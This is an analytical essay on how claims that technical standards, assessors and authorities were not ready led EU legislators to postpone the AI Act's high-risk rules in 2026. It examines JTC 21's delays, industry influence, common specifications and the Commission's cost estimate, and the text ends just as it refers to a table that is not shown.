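# How claims of technical unreadiness are used to delay AI safety rules

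## What a readiness claim is and how AI rules come to depend on standards

In July 2026, EU legislators postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The reason recorded in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) was that technical standards and national oversight bodies were late. The AI Act, in force since August 2024, is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. High-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or scores people for credit, are subject to the Act's strictest requirements short of a ban.

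The legislators' reason is an example of a readiness claim: a statement that authorities cannot yet apply a rule, or that companies cannot yet meet it, because some technical support is missing or immature. The missing support is usually one of these:

- A standard. Engineers have no agreed document that turns the legal demand into tests and thresholds.
- A working tool. The technique that a company would need does not exist, or works too poorly to rely on.
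- An assessor. The law calls for an outside check, and nobody with the authority and the staff can do it in time.
- Guidance. The regulator has not explained how it reads an unclear duty, or whom the duty covers.

Some of these claims are much easier to test than others. Anyone can look up whether a standards body has published a document or a regulator has published its guidelines. When a government cites missing guidance, the government itself is usually late in producing it. Claims about a shortage of assessors take more work to check, because they depend on how many assessors have free capacity. Claims about tools are the hardest to test, because the firms that would have to use a tool often know best how well it works and also gain most from a delay.

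The claims also vary in strength. The strongest is that compliance is impossible, while weaker ones are that it is possible but expensive, or uneven from one country to the next. The EU's 2026 claim was closer to the weaker end. In recital 40 of the amendment, EU legislators wrote that the delays endangered the effective application of the rules and risked "a significant increase in implementation costs".

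### How EU product law divides the work

The AI Act takes its method from EU product-safety law, the system behind the CE mark on toys and machines. *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* (Gornet and Maxwell, 2024) describes how legislators set the goals, known as essential requirements, and leave the technical means to manufacturers and standards bodies. For high-risk AI, these requirements include risk management, data quality, record keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

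These requirements are very broad. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) found no metrics or thresholds in Article 15's robustness requirement, under which a system must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. In the same article, the legislators acknowledged that benchmarks and measurement methods were still lacking. A single threshold would not help much either, because the right test depends on the use. A video filter that protects children should err towards blocking harmless clips, while a shop's shoplifting detector can tolerate false alarms if it catches most thieves. A company cannot know that it has done enough until someone settles such choices, and under the AI Act that job falls mainly to the writers of standards. Tamponi and colleagues doubted that the planned standards would be detailed enough to do it, so even a published standard may not fully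 answer a readiness claim.

Drafting begins when the European Commission, the EU's executive, sends a standardisation request to one or more of three recognised bodies, CEN, CENELEC and ETSI. A standard that one of them writes in response is called a harmonised standard. For the AI Act, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards in ten areas, including risk management, logging and conformity assessment, according to its *General FAQ*. The two bodies' joint committee, JTC 21, writes them. Its experts come from industry, universities and civil society and join through their national standards bodies. Gornet and Maxwell report that almost a third of CEN's publications come from ISO, the global standards organisation, where industry is the largest group of participants.

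The Commission does not draft the standards. Its officials observe JTC 21's meetings and can point out problems early, but in a January 2025 letter the European Commission (2025) described CEN and CENELEC as private-law bodies and wrote that it could only review a standard once it was drafted and decide whether to endorse it. The letter answered questions from Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that later complained to the European Ombudsman, which investigates maladministration in EU institutions. In November 2026 the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to be more open about how the standards are developed (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

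The people who could finish a standard work in private associations that the legislator does not control, and some of them may work for companies that will have to obey the rule. When someone claims that a standard is not ready, those who benefit from the delay may therefore have had some influence over it, though this does not prove that anyone delayed it on purpose.

A finished standard has no special legal force until the Commission has compared it with the law, been satisfied, and published a reference to it in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette. A provider that follows the standard then gets a presumption of conformity, which means authorities must presume that its product meets the requirements the standard covers unless they can prove otherwise. Smith, in *Understanding the different types of standards relevant to EU AI Act compliance*, writes that one of the most widely misunderstood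 points in EU product law is that being a harmonised standard is not enough to create this presumption. So "the standard is ready" can mean that the committee has finished it, that CEN has published it, or that the Commission has cited it in the Official Journal, and the claim may be true of one stage and false of another.

The last step is the conformity assessment, the check before sale that the product meets the requirements. Often the provider does this itself, then signs a declaration and affixes the CE mark. In other cases a notified body has to do it, meaning an organisation, usually private, that an EU state has designated for the purpose. For AI the choice depends partly on whether standards exist, under rules set out in the European Commission's *Article 43*, the online text of that article, and amended in 2026:

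- For most Annex III systems (stand-alone uses in fields such as education, employment and access to services) the provider checks its own system, with or without standards. If no standard exists, it loses the presumption of conformity and the procedure stays the same.
- For biometric systems, which also fall under Annex III, the provider may choose to check its own system only if it has applied harmonised standards or their official substitute. If neither exists, it must go to a notified body.
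- For Annex I systems (AI in products that EU safety law already covers) the provider follows the procedure for that product. Some product laws let a manufacturer skip the outside check if it applies harmonised standards. With AI in the product, it may do so only if it has also applied standards, or the substitute, for all the AI requirements.

For biometric systems and some products, more companies go to outside assessors when a standard is missing, so a shortage of standards can cause a shortage of assessors. New assessors also take time to appear, because a state needs a working authority before it can designate any. Each notified body may assess only the categories of AI system it is designated for.

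### Voluntary standards and the fallback

Harmonised standards are voluntary. Artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Standard Setting* explains that providers may instead interpret the legal text themselves, with the help of guides or legal opinions. Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, tells companies the same in *AI standardisation*. A missing standard therefore does not make compliance legally impossible. The duty applies with or without a standard, which is one way for a company to show that it has complied.

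Gornet and Maxwell call harmonised standards close to obligatory in practice for companies that want to stay competitive, because a company that doesn't follow them must show how its own specifications satisfy the law. They read the EU Court of Justice's 2012 judgment in the *Fra.Bo* case as recognising that a standard can bind in effect, since every other route costs more time and money. Standards are therefore voluntary in law but hard to avoid in practice, and much of the argument over postponing AI rules is about which of these facts should count for more. A large company with a legal department can probably manage without the presumption of conformity that comes from following the standards, but a small one may not know where to start.

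If standards fail to arrive, the AI Act also lets the Commission write technical rules, called common specifications, and a provider that follows them gets the same presumption of conformity. *Article 41*, in the European Commission's online text, sets the conditions. The Commission must have asked for a standard and either been refused, seen the deadline pass, or received something that does not match the request or deals poorly with fundamental rights. In addition, the Official Journal must contain no reference to a suitable standard, and the Commission must expect none "within a reasonable period". That last condition leaves a lot to the Commission's judgement, because it cannot step in as long as it believes a standard is on its way.

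Common specifications are temporary, since the Commission must repeal them once it cites a standard covering the same requirements. Providers may depart from them if they can justify their own solution as at least equivalent. In recital 121, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 40*, the legislators called common specifications an "exceptional fall back solution" and added that the Commission should consider a standard's technical complexity before adopting them. According to MLex's *EU Commission not considering mandatory requirements despite AI standards delays*, Commission officials told EU lawmakers that they were not considering common specifications for high-risk AI. Kommerskollegium's *Common Specifications*, a policy brief from Sweden's National Board of Trade, gives reasons for caution, including unresolved copyright questions and a risk of fragmentation if the EU extends the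 tool to more laws before it reforms the standards system.

Still, when the Commission has the power to fill the gap left by missing standards and doesn't use it, the gap is partly its own choice, whatever its reasons.

Late standards are also an old problem. The Commission counts long delays in standard-setting among the ten biggest barriers in the EU's single market, according to KAN's *Standardisation in the context of European policy objectives*. In October 2026 the Commission proposed a new standardisation law that would set clearer deadlines, define the role of common specifications, and allow interim documents to support conformity until the full standard is finished. It aims to cut the average time for a standard from six years to four, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026). Legislators who pass a law that depends on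 standards due in two or three years are therefore relying on unusually fast work, and they can know this when they vote.

### Ways to delay or soften a duty

Legislators who accept a readiness claim have several instruments to choose from, and they often combine them.

- A later application date. The law stays in force, but the day from which companies must obey the duty moves. The 2026 amendment did this for high-risk AI.
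- A trigger. The duty begins a set time after an authority declares that the support is available. Without a backstop date, the latest day on which the duty applies whether or not the support has arrived, whoever is slow to produce the support also decides when the law starts.
- A grace period. The duty begins, but some or all companies get extra time. In 2026 European Union legislators gave providers four more months to mark AI-generated content if their systems were on the market before 2 August 2026.
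- Suspended fines. Companies must comply, but for a while the regulator cannot fine them. The Act's chapter on general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots, began to apply in August 2025 without fines for the providers of those models, as the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) sets out in its timeline.
- A conditional extension. Only companies that can show specified progress get more time, for instance those that have signed a contract with an assessor by a given day.
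- A feasibility clause. The duty begins on time but demands only what current technology can deliver.

The 2026 amendment also contains a feasibility clause, in its new ban on AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent. If a system was not built for this purpose but foreseeably and reproducibly does it, the provider breaks the ban only if the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. Under recital 12, adequacy depends on the state of the art and on demonstrable effect. Such a clause allows the law to take effect without first settling the question of readiness. Regulators instead have to decide in each enforcement case what good safeguards could have achieved at the time.

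A delay can also have effects that last beyond the new start date, because a separate exemption covers high-risk systems already on the market when the rules begin. If a provider has lawfully sold at least one unit of a given type and model by then, it may keep selling that model without additional obligations as long as the design does not change significantly. Each month of delay therefore gives providers another month to bring models under the exemption.

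### Five questions to put to a readiness claim

Whether a readiness claim is true is a separate question from whether it suits someone. A company that wants a rule gone may be right that no standard exists, and a regulator who doesn't want delay may be wrong about how much a missing document matters. The following questions address truth and interest separately, and they apply to an old American emissions rule as well as to the AI Act.

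1. What did people say was missing? The answer should name the item and the stage it had reached. "Standards are late" is too vague to check.
2. Was it in fact missing on the day the duty was due to begin? A forecast made a year earlier may have been reasonable and still have turned out wrong.
3. Did companies need it in order to comply? For an AI system that ranks job applicants, where the provider checks its own work, a standard is a help. For a biometric system it decides who does the checking.
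4. Who checked the claim? It makes a difference whether legislators relied on the companies under the rule, on the body that was running late, or on someone with no stake in the answer.
5. What happened next? The missing item may have arrived, with or without the extra time. The duty may have begun on its new date, or the same claim may have returned to support another delay.

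## Why the standards for high-risk AI systems in the EU were late

The European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for the AI Act's standards in May 2023, more than a year before the Act entered into force. They accepted the request, which set a deadline of April 2025. That would have given companies about fifteen months to work with the standards before the high-risk rules began to apply in August 2026. By October 2026 CEN and CENELEC had finished only the standard on quality management, and EU legislators had postponed the high-risk rules.

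### Two missed deadlines

In September 2024, seven months before the deadline, CEN and CENELEC reported "significant delays" to the Commission, according to the *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025). In April 2025, they said the work would run into 2026, as Kroet reported in *EU standards bodies flag delays to work on AI Act* (2025).

The Commission then replaced its request on 23 June 2025 with one that reflected the final wording of the Act and set a deadline of 31 August 2025, ten weeks away. CEN and CENELEC had already said publicly that they needed until 2026, so they seemed unlikely to meet the new deadline. According to the European Parliament's research service, they missed it too. In September 2025 the secretariat of JTC 21, the two bodies' AI committee, gave national officials a presentation, published as the Council of the EU's *Standards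 in support of AI Act* (2025). It projected the first standards for the third or fourth quarter of 2026, about when the duties began or later. It also gave the second deadline as August 2026, a year later than the date in the Commission's text.

The standards bodies then changed their own procedure. Normally a working group writes a draft, and the national standards bodies vote and comment on it during a public enquiry of about twelve weeks. The committee revises the text, and the national bodies hold a formal vote before publication. On 30 September 2025 the boards that oversee CEN and CENELEC's work stopped registering new AI projects unrelated to the Commission's request, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which the European Trade Union Confederation helps to produce. Two weeks later they went further. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision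 to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes two exceptional measures:

- A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish the six most delayed drafts, then show them to the working groups for final comments.
- If the national bodies backed a draft at the enquiry, CEN and CENELEC could publish it without the formal vote.

Under the second measure, where there is no formal vote, JTC 21 deals with the enquiry comments in the next version of the standard, so it may publish a text before fixing faults that reviewers have already pointed out. CEN and CENELEC called the package temporary and stressed that the enquiry stays open to everyone. They aimed to have the standards available by the fourth quarter of 2026.

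### What was finished by late 2026

CEN and CENELEC adopted the quality management standard, EN 18286, on 12 July 2026, and the Commission cited it in the Official Journal on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation. The standard covers Article 17 of the Act, on the procedures a provider must have for design, testing, data management and incident reporting. No cited standard yet covers Articles 9 to 15, which set the requirements for the AI system itself, so CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* overstates the standard's effect when it says that it "changes everything".

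The table compares the plans in ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (December 2025) with what followed. The later information comes mainly from Luxembourg's standards office, in Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), and from the European Parliament, whose researchers found that every standard except EN 18286 was still in development in October 2026.

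| Subject and number | Plan in December 2025 | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management, EN 18286 | Enquiry open until 22 January 2026 | Adopted in July, cited in October |
| Risk management, prEN 18228 | Finish the draft by mid-December 2025 | Enquiry from May |
| Logging, prEN 18229-1 | Enquiry from 23 January 2026 | Enquiry from May |
| Transparency and human oversight, prEN 18229-2 and 18229-3 | Enquiry from 23 January 2026, in one draft with logging | Unfinished, now separate drafts |
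| Accuracy and robustness | Enquiry from 11 February 2026 | Absent from Luxembourg's July list of major standards |
| Cybersecurity, prEN 18282 | New draft before Christmas 2025 | Unfinished |
| Bias and datasets, prEN 18283 and 18284 | Working drafts by early 2026 | Unfinished |
| Conformity assessment, prEN 18285 | Enquiry by February 2026 | Unfinished |

Only two drafts reached the enquiry in May, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) and the logging part of its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), and both were several months behind schedule. Germany's standards body, DIN, was taking comments on the risk management draft until 11 November 2026, according to its *AI Risk Management* (2026).

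The only general target for the unfinished standards is still the fourth quarter of 2026, and the history of EN 18286 suggests that they will miss it. Its enquiry opened on 30 October 2025, and the Commission cited it in the Official Journal eleven and a half months later. At that pace, the risk management and logging standards would be cited in spring 2027. Any draft that entered its enquiry after mid-December 2026 would be cited after 2 December 2027, the new start date for stand-alone high-risk systems. This estimate is rough because it is based on a single case. The process could be shorter if the formal vote is skipped, or longer if the subject is more disputed.

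### Explanations for the delay

The Commission requested the standards before the law was final, which probably delayed them by some months but doesn't explain why most were unfinished two years after the Act entered into force. JTC 21 started from the Commission's 2021 proposal while Parliament and the member states were still changing the text, so it had to adjust its drafts to the final wording. But the early start was also an attempt to save time, and the revised request kept the same ten areas and the same scope.

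The standards bodies attribute the delay to the difficulty of the subject and to the way they work. The secretariat told national officials that the standards were highly complex and the first of their kind, that consensus takes time, and that many of the experts who had joined were new to drafting. For example, ETUC says that in late 2025 the working group on the risk management standard was going through more than 400 requests to reconsider points in the draft. On some topics there was also little established practice to write down. Subjects such as trustworthiness still lack scientific consensus, according to an article in The European Files. Davenport writes in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act* that the working group he convenes left out the Act's conditions for using sensitive personal data to correct bias, partly because of a lack of earlier work and of specific knowledge in the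 committee. He asked how anyone could standardise a phrase like "strictly necessary".

At JTC 21's meeting in Copenhagen in November 2025, Commission representatives blamed the delays largely on a lack of technical expertise. About 200 people had registered for the meeting, so the shortage must be of experienced drafters. This fits the secretariat's remark about newcomers. It also fits the account of an officer in one national AI committee, who told Corporate Europe Observatory, the campaign group whose complaint led to the Ombudsman's inquiry, that about twenty people follow the work and at most five write the standards.

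Another dispute was about ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) quotes an unnamed expert who described a strong push from large US technology companies to use it as the AI Act's quality management standard. Sebastian Hallensleben, then JTC 21's chair, explained that 42001 deals with an organisation and its processes, whereas the Act deals with products. The ISO standard also uses "risk" to mean risk to the organisation, while the Act uses it to mean risk to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. Under the ISO meaning, the campaign group argues, a company could have weighed harm to people's rights against its own profit. The Commission later ruled 42001 unsuitable for Article 17.

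Corporate Europe Observatory says this argument delayed the start of work on the quality management standard by more than a year. adamleonsmith writes in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that the project was approved in October 2024, seventeen months after the Commission's request, which supports that claim. But the quality management standard was the first to be finished, so this dispute can't be the main reason the others are even later.

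Some of the people Corporate Europe Observatory interviewed suggested that large technology companies might have delayed the work on purpose because they prefer to write standards at the global level. The group does not point to any particular act of obstruction. Companies could have slowed the committee down simply by arguing for the standard that suited them, which its rules allow.

The Commission's reviews also affected the timing. In its February 2026 reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission said that about a dozen officials had carried out its first full review of all the drafts in February 2025. They found problems with the standards' technical detail, structure and scope, and with how they fitted together. The committee then had only two months left before the original deadline. In late 2025 the Commission told the cybersecurity group that its draft needed a series of improvements, and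 the group began a comprehensive rewrite. Such checks take time, but they make the Commission less likely to refuse to cite a finished standard.

A lack of settled methods and experienced drafters is the best-supported explanation, since the Commission, the secretariat and a working group convenor each describe some part of it. It also suggests that the claim that the standards weren't ready was true, in that most of them did not exist. The Commission and the standards bodies knew this long before August 2026.

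### Who sits on JTC 21

CEN and CENELEC publish no list of JTC 21's members. Under their code of conduct, participants may not reveal who else took part, or for whom they work, without consent. Corporate Europe Observatory therefore searched LinkedIn and other public pages and found 143 people who appeared to be involved:

- 54 worked for companies and 24 for consultancies, together 55 per cent.
- 23 came from universities and think tanks, or 16 per cent.
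- 13 came from civil society, or 9 per cent.

Nearly a quarter of the company representatives worked for US firms, including four people each from Microsoft and IBM. The group acknowledges that its count is incomplete. The Commission spoke of more than 200 experts, and the group could not confirm everyone's membership. It saw no reason to expect a bias, but people who mention committee work on LinkedIn may be more likely to be consultants or company staff.

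The Commission's statements about who takes part in the standards work do not agree. In January 2025 it acknowledged that industry "still represents the majority of participants" and called this a functional feature of technical standards. In February 2026 it cited a survey, begun in March 2025 by JTC 21's inclusiveness group, in which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. The membership may have changed in the meantime, or the two counts may have classified people differently. An independent consultant, for instance, could be counted as industry or as independent. Outsiders can't settle the question, because the survey results are on a platform that only participants can open.

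In their reply to the Ombudsman's inquiry, which the Commission attached to its own, CEN and CENELEC defended their openness rather than the balance of the membership. They wrote that their rules keep working documents within the participating bodies, but that anyone may comment during the public enquiry. They also said they had done more than usual to inform the public, with a website, a LinkedIn group and a newsletter that had about 500 subscribers. In their October 2025 statement, they claimed the widest participation ever in European AI standardisation. These claims are compatible with companies still holding most of the seats.

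Influence over the standards also depends on who leads the work and who votes, not just on headcount. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, leads the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment, so large companies do not run everything. But the national delegations hold the votes, and the EU-funded groups that speak for consumers and trade unions have none. Corporate Europe Observatory reports that Microsoft staff regularly headed at least three delegations. A head of delegation must present the position the national committee has agreed, but has some influence over how the committee reaches it.

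The Commission rejected applying the conflict-of-interest rules for its own expert groups to JTC 21. Those rules would exclude companies that provide AI systems and deprive the committee of technical knowledge it is already short of. This is a fair point, but the public still cannot see which drafters work for companies that have to comply.

### Whether companies could comply without the standards

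Providers of most stand-alone high-risk systems can legally comply without the standards, because they check these systems themselves and lose only the presumption of conformity.

Much of the work can begin without a harmonised standard. A company can keep logs, write technical documentation, assign people to oversee the system and test it on different groups of users. It can also draw on existing international standards, although they give no legal protection under the Act. Luxembourg's July 2026 list includes 44 published by the ISO/IEC committee on AI, with documents on data quality, treating unwanted bias and testing the robustness of neural networks.

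Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026), in *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, tried such a check on software that reads emotions from faces, originally part of an interactive art installation. They used a catalogue of criteria from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation, and examined two of its six areas, reliability and fairness. In the first round, the data contained too little information about people's race and age to judge whether the system was fair. They rebuilt the model with better data, and the new version was more accurate and met the criteria in both areas. They found the exercise useful for improving the system but concluded that such a catalogue cannot replace harmonised standards, because a company still can't know whether it has complied with the law.

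In their example, the missing standards also change the company's legal position. Emotion recognition is in the biometric part of Annex III, so without standards the system has to go to a notified body. EN 18286 does not change this, because it covers none of the requirements for the system itself. Autischer and colleagues point out that certification bodies lack objective criteria without standards, so two of them might judge the same system differently.

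The argument in businesses' favor is that they cannot build to requirements this vague. The Act sets no thresholds for robustness. It also requires providers to reduce risk to an acceptable level and to use representative data, without specifying what level is acceptable or how representative the data must be. Engineers have to choose tests and thresholds early in the design. If a later standard sets different ones, the company may have to rebuild the system or defend its first choice against what has become the normal way to comply. Small firms are the least able to pay for either. Tamponi and colleagues describe the result for robustness as an excessive burden of interpretation, with a risk of arbitrary choices.

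People with no interest in weaker rules say much the same. Corporate Europe Observatory, which accuses large companies of trying to hollow out the Act, writes that without the standards, companies don't know what terms such as "transparency" and "risk management" legally mean. Sven Stevenson of the Dutch data protection authority, which will enforce part of the Act, told Euronews in December 2024 that standards were a way to give companies certainty and that time was running out.

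This argument is strongest for accuracy, robustness and bias, where the right test depends on the use. It is much weaker for logging and documentation, where a company can start with something sensible and improve it later. It is also unclear how much the standards will help. Hallensleben said that standards bodies tend to focus on process rather than results, so a company may get a list of steps and still have to choose its own thresholds. Following the steps would give the company valuable legal certainty, but the benefit to the people its system judges is less clear.

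So the claim that companies could not comply was wrong for most Annex III systems, though it was reasonable to say that they would comply at a higher cost, with less certainty and in different ways.

### Why the Commission did not write the rules itself

The Commission could have tried to adopt common specifications under Article 41 in place of the missing standards. The missed deadline met one of the article's conditions by September 2025 at the latest. But CEN and CENELEC were promising delivery in late 2026, so the Commission could still argue that it expected a suitable standard within a reasonable period.

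The Commission did not rely on that argument in its February 2026 reply to the Ombudsman. It wrote that it was "not planning to develop common specifications" at that stage. It said it valued the standards process for reflecting the state of the art and a consensus of industry and society, and that it remained committed to helping JTC 21 finish. It might issue guidance to fill gaps in the meantime, and would reconsider common specifications if the finished standards turned out to be inadequate.

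Article 41 allows common specifications when standards are late as well as when they are bad, but the Commission was treating them only as a remedy for bad standards. Its reply came less than six months before the high-risk rules were due to start, and it had already proposed in November 2025 to delay those rules until standards and other support were available.

There were practical reasons for caution, although the Commission did not cite them. Its officials would have faced the same unsettled questions as JTC 21, with fewer people. They also could not simply have copied JTC 21's drafts, because contributing experts assign the rights to CEN and CENELEC. But the Commission told the Ombudsman that its own staff had the expertise to judge every draft, and Article 41 did not require it to cover all ten areas at once. It could have started with biometric systems, whose providers would have regained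 the option of checking their own products.

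## How late standards became a postponement of the EU's high-risk rules

In early July 2025, 46 executives from companies including Airbus, Lufthansa, Mercedes-Benz, the chip-machine maker ASML and the AI developer Mistral asked the European Commission to pause the AI Act for two years. They argued that the EU's complex rules endangered Europe's AI ambitions and its industries' ability to compete (The Star, *European companies urge EU to delay AI rules*, 2025). They also wanted a reasonable timeline for compliance and a simpler law (MLex, *Mistral, Airbus, ASML join calls to delay EU AI Act*, 2025). These are different complaints, since a late standard is a reason to wait and an overly complicated law is a reason to change the law, but a two-year pause suits companies that hold either view.

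### From a refusal to a proposal

In June the Commission said it was open to a pause if the tools for compliance weren't ready in time. On 4 July its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, rejected a pause despite pressure from some companies and several EU countries (Foo, 2025, *Artificial intelligence rules to go ahead, no pause, EU Commission says*, Reuters). He told journalists there would be no grace period and "no stop the clock", the Brussels phrase for moving a law's dates without changing its content.

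The refusal looks narrower in the transcript of the European Commission's *Midday press briefing from 04/07/2025* (2025) than it did in the headlines. Regnier explained that Parliament and the Council had set the dates in law and the Commission had to enforce them. This was correct, since the Commission can't change such a date by itself. But it can propose a new law, and Regnier mentioned in the same answer that a simplification package would come later in the year.

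A reporter then asked about an interview that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, had given that week. The reporter said Virkkunen had promised a decision on stopping the clock within a month and had said companies should have a year to comply after the standards were finished. Regnier did not contradict this. His only comment on the standards was that the Commission doesn't write them and that they "will be ready when they will be ready". So Virkkunen was apparently already thinking of tying the start of the rules to the standards while the Commission's spokesperson was ruling out a pause.

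CEN and CENELEC missed their August deadline. Many member states also missed the 2 August 2025 deadline for naming the authorities that would enforce the Act. The Commission then collected opinions through a call for evidence, a panel of small firms, a meeting with companies and a survey. On 23 October the EU's heads of state and government asked the Commission for ambitious simplification of digital rules. It published its proposal on 19 November, five weeks after the call for evidence closed.

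Most companies that replied complained about late support, but not always about late standards. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), which accompanied the proposal, reports that 77.5 per cent of the AI developers in one consultation named the timeline for the high-risk rules as their main challenge, given the late standards, guidance and authorities. In the survey, 52.5 per cent complained of delays in standardisation, but 75 per cent complained of ambiguous requirements and a lack of guidance. The small firms on the panel worried most about which rules applied to them (30 per cent), while 18 per cent mentioned access to standards, guidance or other tools. The Commission could have met much of this demand by publishing its own guidelines sooner. Consumer groups and other NGOs, and even some standards bodies, warned the Commission that a delay might discourage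 companies from investing in compliance.

### The trigger and the fixed dates

The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) was the proposal for what became the 2026 amendment. Its central idea was to start the high-risk rules when support for companies was available. Niestadt (2026), in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing from Parliament's research service, explains how the trigger would have worked:

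1. The Commission would decide that adequate support existed. This could be harmonised standards, common specifications or the Commission's own guidelines.
2. The rules would apply six months later to Annex III systems, such as hiring software, and twelve months later to Annex I systems, which are part of products like lifts and toys.
3. If no decision came in time, the rules would apply anyway from 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. These were the backstop dates.

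If the Commission had made its decision on 1 February 2027, the rules would have applied to hiring software from 1 August 2027 and to toys from 1 February 2028. A decision after 2 June 2027 would have had no effect on hiring software, because the backstop date would have come before the six-month wait ended.

The trigger sensibly tied the delay to its cause, so the protection would start early if the standards arrived early. But it gave the Commission a lot of discretion, because the Commission would have judged whether support was sufficient while also producing some of that support. It could have decided that its own guidelines were enough while most standards were still missing. CADE, a project that follows digital policy, pointed out in *EU's Digital Omnibus proposes major delay to AI Act high-risk rules* that the Commission could also have started the countdown to the rules sooner than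 companies expected, which left them with a "moving target". An engineering team that has to redesign a product needs to know the date well in advance.

The Council, which represents the member states, removed the trigger in its position of 13 March 2026 and set fixed dates instead. Parliament's internal market and civil liberties committees did the same on 18 March, by 101 votes to 9 with 8 abstentions. The full Parliament followed on 26 March by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. Its members gave "predictability and legal certainty" as the reason. According to PPC Land's *EU Parliament committee backs AI Act delay with fixed 2027 deadline*, the committees argued that the Commission's mechanism left businesses unable to plan investment and development.

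Businesses disagreed about whether the rules should start on a fixed date. CCIA Europe, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta, asked for the same fixed dates that the legislators chose. SMEunited, which represents small firms, wanted the start to depend on the availability of standards and official guidance. Connect Europe and GSMA, which represent telecoms companies, asked for a full year after the standards were in place. Small firms depend more on the standards, so they have good reason to want the start date tied to them, while large companies gain more from knowing the date.

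The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) set fixed dates that delay the rules by the maximum the Commission had proposed, sixteen months for Annex III systems and twelve for Annex I systems. Besides late standards and authorities, recital 40 cites late common specifications and other guidance as a reason for the new dates. The Commission was responsible for writing the common specifications and much of the guidance.

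This change may not have delayed the duties much. At the pace of the first standard, EN 18286, the Commission could hardly have declared the set complete before June 2027, although it might have accepted a partial set with guidelines. But the law no longer allows an earlier start, even if the support arrives early. If the standards are late again, the duties will begin without them unless legislators pass another postponement. In recital 40, legislators asked the Commission to have the support in place "in due time". They set dates for some of the Commission's own documents, including guidelines on how the Act fits with product law (1 August 2027) and guidance on monitoring systems after sale (2 September 2027). Companies with Annex III systems will have three months to use the monitoring guidance before their duties begin.

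For Annex I systems, the claim that support would be missing was partly a forecast. The rules for these systems were due to start in August 2027, thirteen months after the amendment became law, and the standards bodies were still aiming to deliver in late 2026. The forecast may well have been right, given how many drafts hadn't reached a public enquiry. Manufacturers also need time to redesign products after a standard appears. But legislators could have waited for another year of evidence before moving the date for products, and they chose the certainty of setting a new date early.

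In *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus*, the policy analyst Caroli argued that missing authorities were a better reason for a delay than late standards. Companies can show compliance without standards, but nobody can enforce the law in a member state that hasn't set up its authorities. This is a strong argument about enforcement, but it doesn't explain why companies could not start complying. A missing authority holds up companies directly only when they need an outside assessor. The Commission's staff similarly expected the cost of late authorities to be mostly indirect, with the shortage of assessors as the most serious part. Providers of most stand-alone systems check their own products, so for those systems, delaying enforcement would have addressed this problem without delaying the duties.

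Negotiators from Parliament and the Council failed to reach a deal in April 2026 but reached one in early May, according to SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Parliament approved the text on 16 June and the Council on 29 June. The regulation, dated 8 July, appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the original rules would have begun to apply. From November 2025 to July 2026, companies with high-risk systems therefore had to prepare for the date in the law while expecting a later one.

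### How the Commission estimated the savings

The Commission did not carry out an impact assessment, the formal study that compares several options for a new law and their costs and benefits. It said that the amendments were "technical in nature" and that there were no policy options worth testing and comparing. It relied mainly on its own internal analysis and the consultations.

This justification is hard to accept for the postponement. The Commission's guidelines call for an impact assessment when it has a choice between options, and it clearly had a choice here. It could have proposed a delay for biometric systems only, suspended fines for a year while the duties applied, or written common specifications for the requirements whose standards were furthest behind. The Council and Parliament took only four months to find another option, fixed dates. Lack of time is a better excuse, since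 a full impact assessment in late 2025 might have left no time to change the law before August 2026. But CEN and CENELEC had reported significant delays in September 2024, so the Commission could have started the assessment much earlier.

In place of an assessment, the staff document gives one figure for the benefit of the postponement, a saving of €68 million to €204 million a year. It works like this:

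- The Commission's 2021 impact assessment for the AI Act put the maximum cost of the high-risk rules at €100 million to €500 million a year for all providers, plus about €100 million for verification. That makes €200 million to €600 million, if standards are available.
- In the September 2025 survey, companies estimated how much more they would pay without standards. Commission staff put the average increase at 34 per cent.
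- 34 per cent of €200 million is €68 million, and 34 per cent of €600 million is €204 million.

The survey went to signatories of the AI Pact, companies that had promised to apply parts of the Act early. The staff reported 44 responses, but companies could choose which sections to answer. On the extra cost of missing standards, 20 per cent expected an increase of over 80 per cent, 13.33 per cent one of 50 to 80 per cent, and 26.67 per cent one of 20 to 50 per cent. The rest couldn't give a figure.

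These shares are three, two and four fifteenths, so the number of answers must be a multiple of 15. There were 44 responses in total, so the number was either 15 or 30. If 15 companies answered, the three groups contained three, two and four companies, and six gave no figure.

Commission staff did not explain how they got from these answers to 34 per cent, but one method gives exactly that result. It takes 80 for the top group, the midpoints of 65 and 35 for the other two, and zero for every company that gave no figure:

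(3 × 80 + 2 × 65 + 4 × 35 + 6 × 0) ÷ 15 = 34

With 30 answers, every count doubles and the average stays the same. The table shows that the result depends heavily on what one assumes about the companies that gave no figure.

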